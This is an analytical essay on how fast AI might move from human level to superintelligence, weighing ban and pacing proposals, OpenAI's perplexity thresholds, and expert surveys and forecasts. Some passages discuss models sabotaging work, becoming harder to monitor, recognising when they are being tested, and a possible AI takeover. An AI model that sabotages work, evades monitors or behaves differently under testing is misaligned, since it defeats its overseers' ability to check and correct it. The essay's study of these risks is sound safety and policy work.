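Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency. Casar describes the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". People may not learn whether they can control a system until after somebody has built it, so the agency would need a test it can apply earlier.

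A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, so support crossed the usual political lines. The statement was very short and did not settle who would decide that a consensus existed. Under a law on these terms, SSI would have to stop at once, because superintelligence is its only goal, but a company that says it is building better coding agents could continue for years before anyone established that it was building superintelligence.

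Amodei rejects a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes his view that a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he suggested limiting the speed of development instead, so that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. A 90-day wait would limit AI to about four generations a year. That would rule out the runaway growth that Ord analysed, in which the time between generations shrinks towards zero, but each generation could still be a very large step.

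### The exchange in Persuasion

An international treaty would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states if they signed it and others could check that they complied. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for such a treaty in the magazine Persuasion. A critic replied in the same magazine, dismissing his scenario as science fiction. The critic favours government standards and tests for the more powerful systems, but thinks that fear of superintelligence is drowning out sober discussion of them.

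The author points out that AI might save humanity from dangers such as pandemics and asteroids. A system that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it. This is a good argument against banning all AI. It counts against Miotti's treaty only if vaccines and asteroid defences require superintelligence, since the treaty would still allow weaker systems.

The reply's main argument against a leap is that self-improvement cannot run away, because virtually all real processes reach a steady state where no further improvement is possible. That premise is plausible, but it does not establish how high the steady state is. Chess programs improve more slowly than they once did, but they are hundreds of rating points above the world champion. In the simple model of AI research, if r is 0.7, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last, but quality still rises 32-fold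 in about five years. Fears about superintelligence require only that improvement continue until AI is far beyond human ability, and the argument does not show that it will stop before then.

The author also makes the comparison with programming languages that CSET described. That comparison was reasonable when a person specified every program, but it fits less well when agents propose experiments and choose the next step themselves, even if people still set the research goals.

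Recent evidence goes against the author's view that AI has become easier to understand because a user can click on a chatbot's "thinking" and read its deliberations. OpenAI, which makes one of those chatbots, says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

The reply's strongest point is about measurement. Its author argues that intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, and that passing the bar exam does not make a machine a competent lawyer. This argument doesn't remove the danger, because an AI that excels at breaking into computers is dangerous whatever its overall intelligence. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a legal limit on how intelligent AI may become.

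### Limits in stages

Some people inside AI companies want to slow the approach to superintelligence without banning it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees, including some at OpenAI, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts it among the earlier calls behind a proposal that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November. The letter shows that the concern extends well beyond a few executives, although employees, unlike Altman and Brockman, can't commit their companies to anything.

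Their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, has two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, with limits that could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each in a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want the limits even for a perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.

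When Sutskever was still at OpenAI, he, Altman and Brockman had already written that people should decide democratically on the limits and goals of such systems, as The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported. OpenAI's proposal of a measure is new.

Thresholds would rule out a fast takeoff by setting a minimum time between human-level AI and superintelligence. If there were six thresholds in between, and developers needed at least four months to demonstrate safeguards at each, the transition would take at least two years, however fast AI research became. With only one threshold, or if each demonstration took a week, the limits would hardly slow development.

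Such thresholds would not rule out a straight shot in SSI's sense. A company could pass every threshold in private and sell nothing until it released a superintelligence. The public would see a leap unless the rules also required developers to announce each threshold they passed.

### What developers would have to measure

Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests, and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested this on the same day as Wang's post. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. The measure comes from pre-training, where the penalty for each token is −log p, and p is the probability the model gave that token. A model's log-perplexity is its average penalty on text held back from training, and a lower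 score is better.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports OpenAI's scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.7 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent on geometric average. A score of 0.76 corresponds to 47 per cent, and 0.69 to 50 per cent. The models therefore became much more capable while their predictions improved only modestly.

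A developer can compute this score throughout a training run. The score falls gradually even with a much better method, so the developer can stop when it reaches the threshold. A limit on computing power would be easier to get around. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

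But perplexity doesn't measure what developers add after pre-training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made until late 2025, including the reasoning models that changed Kilpatrick's mind about a straight shot. The "other tests" would have had to catch all of those models.

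Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one company's software cuts a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 800. If their models predict the whole passage equally well, a score of 0.8 at the first company corresponds to 1.0 at the second. Scoring per character would solve this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of training. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text, so if it did not correct for the change, its chart understates the later improvement. Ord suspects that the shape of the chart may be partly an artefact of measurement.

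According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki lists several of these weaknesses himself and adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable even to the best model. If the lowest possible score is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same improvement removes about a sixth. A limit of 0.68 might therefore be close to the best possible score or far from it.

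Perplexity also doesn't provide a comparison between AI and people, which the first of OpenAI's principles requires. People are poor at guessing the next token, and models much weaker than today's beat them at it, so their scores would put human level far back in the history of language models. Any single comparison is doubtful because AI abilities are uneven across tasks. A limit of "twice as capable as people" means little for a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but also mishandle an expense claim.

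Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki agrees that it was not obvious beforehand. Regulators therefore can't place a threshold just before a dangerous ability. They can make the steps small, so that developers have time to examine one surprising ability before they produce the next. This is the best argument for stages, and it holds even if perplexity is not an exact measure of intelligence.

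Developers would also have to measure the safeguards. Altman and Brockman say the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. One test would be to plant 200 acts of sabotage in a model's work and count how many the monitor finds. Finding 190 would be a good result, but it wouldn't show how well the monitor finds kinds of sabotage that people hadn't thought of. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. He wants developers to stay below the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

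Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, and METR's Cotra hoped other companies would follow. But Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to a laboratory that exceeded it. The lack of checks matters most to a company in OpenAI's position. OpenAI says it paused training in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without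 knowing whether others were applying comparable standards. It would face the same uncertainty at every limit unless somebody outside the companies could inspect their unreleased models.

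## How long the step would take: surveys, forecasts and the record of progress

Without thresholds like those Altman and Brockman proposed, people can only forecast how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. Most forecasts that reach the press are instead about when human-level AI will arrive. PYMNTS's October 2025 article *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* is typical. Its date comes from a survey that also asked how soon much better machines would follow, which is more relevant to a leap. The 2,778 participants answered in October 2023, almost a year before the first reasoning models.

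### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has run this survey four times, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the first three rounds. In each round, AI Impacts asked a few hundred participants what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is much stricter than Google DeepMind's, which is based on the median person. It is also stricter than the one in an earlier expert survey, which, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), required only a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human.

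| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Number of participants | 213–225 | 339–371 | 281–298 |

The typical researcher therefore gave a leap within two years of HLMI a 10 per cent chance. The medians come from separate answers, not from one person's forecast, but treating them as a single forecast gives a rough idea of how long the step would take. If the chance that vastly better AI has arrived rises evenly from 10 per cent two years after HLMI to 60 per cent thirty years after, it passes 50 per cent at about 24 years.

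Participants found the argument for an intelligence explosion more plausible than these figures suggest. AI Impacts described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress speeds up more than tenfold in under five years. In all three rounds, the median participant put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent. The two views are compatible if technology speeds up a great deal but AI itself takes longer to become vastly better than people.

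Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which participants gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047, but their views on what would happen in the two years after it did not change. This may mean that researchers have a settled opinion about the step, or that few of them have thought about it much. The second seems more likely, because wording strongly affects their other answers. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance, participants put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. Participants also expected the automation of every occupation in 2116, 69 years later than the automation of every task, although the two events are nearly the same.

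The participants have also greatly overestimated at least once how long AI would take. In 2023 they expected it to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later, though a mathematician chose the approach.

The fourth round of the AI Impacts survey brought the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward again, to 2042, and the date for automating all occupations to 2098. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues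 AI Impacts used to compile its list. Portfolio's article gives arrival dates and estimates of risk, but no estimate of how long the step to superintelligence would take.

Many researchers doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. In a survey that AAAI, an association of AI researchers, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers a similar question between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 52 per cent said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent that current methods were enough and 26 per cent that they might be. The questions differ too much to tell whether opinion has shifted, and both are about reaching AGI, not the step from AGI to superintelligence.

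The Cybernews poll contains some indirect evidence about a human-level stage. About 22 per cent of respondents said that AGI, in the sense of matching a well-trained person on a broad range of intellectual tasks, already existed, but only 6 per cent said the same of superintelligence. Roughly a sixth of respondents or more, which is only about 17 people, must therefore think that AI has reached human level and not yet gone far beyond it. That is hard to reconcile with the view that no such stage exists.

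The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are late partly because the institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

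The institute often asks its experts to predict what the rest of the panel will say, and their answers are easy to misreport. According to a discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, its post presenting the panel, the institute corrected a report that gave one such answer as a plain probability. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say AI progress by 2030 most closely matched the "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. An expert could make this prediction while being almost certain that most panellists would not choose "rapid".

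### Forecasts of the interval

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a question on this interval titled *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021). It covers the time from the first "weak" AGI, a system that passes a short list of tests, to the first superintelligent AI. The median answer was 42.2 months in November 2024, a month before Kilpatrick's post. It fell to 29.9 months by July 2025 and was back up to 32.8 in October, when 332 people had answered. The pooled forecast gave a 25% chance that the interval would be under about nine and a half months and a 25% chance that it would be more than eleven years.

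In Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), forecasters estimate the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. Their median moved slightly the other way, rising from 19.7 months in December 2024 to 21.2 in October 2025. All these figures predate the models and research claims of 2026.

They also fit badly with the site's arrival dates. In July 2026 Metaculus listed August 2028 for weak AGI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Adding 33 months to August 2028 gives May 2031, so superintelligence would arrive more than a year before the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added, and far more people answer the questions about dates, but the site still does not have one consistent forecast of the step.

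The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published the most detailed estimates. *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, describes a takeoff of about one year. The group had asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no additional computing power. Most said somewhat faster, and in the scenario such modest gains compound.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind the scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence and quoted Kokotajlo, one of the authors, as saying that things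 seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

The group objected that The Guardian, The Washington Post and The Independent had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the median year in its new one, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Even within a single forecast, the most likely year and the median can be far apart. If someone gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less than 10 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median may be after 2030.

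By April 2026 forecast dates were getting earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The term means a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason for the earlier date was that the length of tasks AI can complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half months as they had previously assumed.

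Forecasts of this kind are sensitive to small assumptions. Suppose that AI can complete 12-hour tasks today and that an automated coder must complete tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours. The length of task would have to double 7.4 times, which would take about 30 months at four months per doubling. It would take 22 months if each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, and 41 months if each took 10 per cent more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one such assumption in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The project conceded in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any length would be enough.

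The largest revision followed METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now making progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past, a rate reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 per cent. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development much, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning one good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

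These numbers imply a very short interval. Someone who gives the superhuman AI researcher a 70 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, and the broader system a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, thinks that if the AI researcher arrives in 2027, the broader system has about a seven in ten chance of arriving by the end of that year. But the interval does not start at AGI in the usual sense, because a superhuman AI researcher may still be bad at many other jobs.

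Simple extrapolations in the November update put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When the group ran its full model and kept only the cases that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. That date deserves little weight because the model had given such an acceleration a very low probability. The matching cases therefore have extreme settings, and the unexpected estimate is also a reason to doubt the model.

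Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that others treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He had long taken the companies' own statements at face value, so he was also puzzled that METR's report surprised so many people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of one report whose own estimate was very uncertain.

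Predicting next year's benchmark scores accurately doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust, because people who agree on those scores can still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Participants in a survey of predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores and gave a median forecast of 2030 for human-level AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no significant difference in accuracy between those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later.

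### Smooth on one measure, abrupt on another

If AI has already advanced in leaps, another one would be less surprising. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the broadest public measure of AI progress, combines many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models that were never tested on the same benchmarks can be compared indirectly. The units are arbitrary, and a gain of ten points means only that a model does better on harder tests.

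GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at some 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis gives 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. Progress on the index therefore sped up once, around the time reasoning models appeared, and was then steady.

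The apparent second acceleration in the scores of those four models alone is too little evidence of a takeoff. The rate rose from about 11.5 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 to about 16 between GPT-5 and Astra, but both rates would have been about 14 if GPT-5 had scored two points higher.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement on the company's own version of the index over nearly the same period. Both findings can be true, because Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company, while METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. A company can also speed up by catching up with the leader. If the leader gains 15 points a year and a company ten points behind gains 25, the company draws level in a year without the frontier speeding up. This would fit the lower estimate METR got when it included other companies' models.

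The growth in METR's time horizons looks smoother or more dramatic depending on the chart's scale. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The growth is close to a straight line on a chart where each step up the axis is a doubling, but on an ordinary chart it is almost flat for years and then rises steeply. METR's table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019, although a correction two months later cut recent values by up to 20 per cent.

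Measured progress also depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80 per cent success rate its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so a user who needs reliable work would have noticed little progress.

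Ordinary users often notice even less of the progress. The longest time horizon of any model quadrupled in about a year, from o1's 41 minutes to 2 hours and 53 minutes, but Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that most of the progress of 2025 was in coding agents that few people used. OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because the old ones already answered that user's questions well enough.

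Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has reached a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its present tasks, too few of which are very long. If a model fails only five of the very long tasks, an update that solves two more may raise its estimated horizon by many hours or hardly at all, depending on which two they are. The test therefore could not properly measure a leap from 16 hours to a month of work, and an apparent leap could be noise.

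AI scores have risen most abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. People can solve all the puzzles, but the best AI score was 0.5 per cent when ARC Prize released them in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with other software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The higher score is not comparable with the March result.

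The score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months. At 14 to 16 points a year, the Capabilities Index would have risen only about seven points in that time. The score appears to leap partly because, if most of a test's puzzles are about equally hard, a steadily improving model fails nearly all of them until it is good enough, and then solves most of them within a few months.

One can check this by converting the scores to odds. A score of 0.5 per cent is odds of 1 to 199, 30.2 per cent is about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7 per cent is about 1.7 to 1. The odds grew roughly threefold a month from March to July, and a little more slowly from July to September. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the most abrupt result in recent AI is nearly a straight line. Three scores from two companies can't establish a trend, but they show how steady improvement can produce a sudden rise on one test.

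### AlphaGo and the value of a smooth past

People who agree on the chart can still disagree about what it implies. Christiano expects AI to keep roughly to its trends, because many people are looking for improvements and will adopt each one as soon as it is worthwhile. Yudkowsky gives much less weight to the history of other technologies. He thinks a measure can move smoothly without making it possible to predict when the important abilities will appear, and OpenAI's perplexity scores support him to some extent.

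Both sides of the debate can cite AlphaGo. In 2013 the best Go programs still needed a head start of four stones to beat a strong professional. AlphaGo beat the European champion without one in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Extending the earlier trend would have put such a win several years later.

A gradualist can answer that small teams with modest computers had produced the earlier trend and left much undone, so the program improved quickly when Google's DeepMind brought in far more people and chips. On this account, jumps happen in neglected fields, and language models are far from neglected, since companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them.

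That reply is strong for present methods but weaker for a new method that hardly anyone is trying, because spending on scaling language models doesn't use up the easy gains from other approaches. AlphaGo combined neural networks with search in a way that earlier programs had not. SSI claims that its approach differs from everyone else's, and if that approach works, AlphaGo would be a better precedent than the smooth progress of language models.

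AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, also shows how short a human-level stage can be. In 2017 it started from random play and, in less than two days of training, went through the whole human range from beginner to world champion and passed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Yet DeepMind had worked on Go for years before it could start that run. A program can also check without error who won a game of Go, and most human work has no such check.

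According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause, in talks and an interview in November 2026. He can expect this without adopting Yudkowsky's position, because smooth progress can still be fast, and AI that doubles the pace of research at a leading company is the kind of precursor he said would come first.

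Christiano's own 2018 definition, which is based on economic growth, would count the takeoff as fast if AI transformed the world within a year, because output would almost certainly not have doubled over four years first. Yudkowsky would then have been right that weaker AI has little effect on growth figures, and Christiano right that there would be visible warning in the technology itself.

### How often technologies jump

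To judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends for sudden advances. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers picked a measure, worked out how fast it had been improving, and expressed each advance as the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce it. For example, if the record bridge length had been rising by 2 metres a year and a new bridge beat the record by 250 metres, that would be a jump of 125 years.

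Grace found ten events that each clearly added, at once, more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. According to AI Impacts, another five clearly added between ten and a hundred years, and 48 more seemed to add at least ten, though the trends were too unclear for a firm judgement. Large jumps do happen, but ten in 37 is not the chance that a given technology will have one, because the researchers deliberately looked for abrupt cases. AI Impacts says this heavily skewed the sample towards large jumps.

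The size of a technological jump depends on the measure used, for nuclear weapons as much as for AI. The first nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but they were so expensive that energy per dollar changed far less.

By these standards AI has not jumped. Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, so a model would have to beat the trend by 140 points to gain ten years. The whole rise from GPT-4 to Astra is 41 points. But ten years is a very long time in such a fast field. If time horizons double every four months, a model only one year ahead of the trend could do tasks eight times as long as expected. People would probably call that a leap, though it would be far too small to count in Grace's study. The historical record is therefore better evidence against a jump worth decades of progress than against unusually large progress in a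 single year.

### Which estimates have moved

Kilpatrick's remark that a straight shot was becoming more probable was about a company's plan to skip products, which these questions don't cover. The questions do bear on the forecast of a short takeoff. Estimates of when it would happen have shifted much more clearly than estimates of how long it would take.

| Source | Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
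|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 (2016) | 2042 (December 2024) |
| AI Impacts | Chance of vastly better AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (2016) | 10% (2023) |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | June 2033 (October 2025) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus | Weak AGI to superintelligence | 42.2 months (November 2024) | 32.8 months (October 2025) |
| Metaculus | Weak AGI to superintelligent oracle | 19.7 months (December 2024) | 21.2 months (October 2025) |
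| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 (before METR's report) | 2027 (November 2026) |

In the eleven months around Kilpatrick's post, Metaculus users shortened their forecast for one interval by about a fifth and slightly lengthened their forecast for the other. As of autumn 2023, AI researchers as a group had not changed their expectations for the two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only the AI Futures Project and a few others now expect the broader system to follow within months, and their main new evidence is about the pace of research at one company.

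Some close observers thus consider a direct leap much more likely than they did in November 2026. The evidence on the wider field is too old to show whether its views have changed. AI Impacts could find out by asking researchers again what they expect in the two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), now that the researchers have seen the models of 2026.
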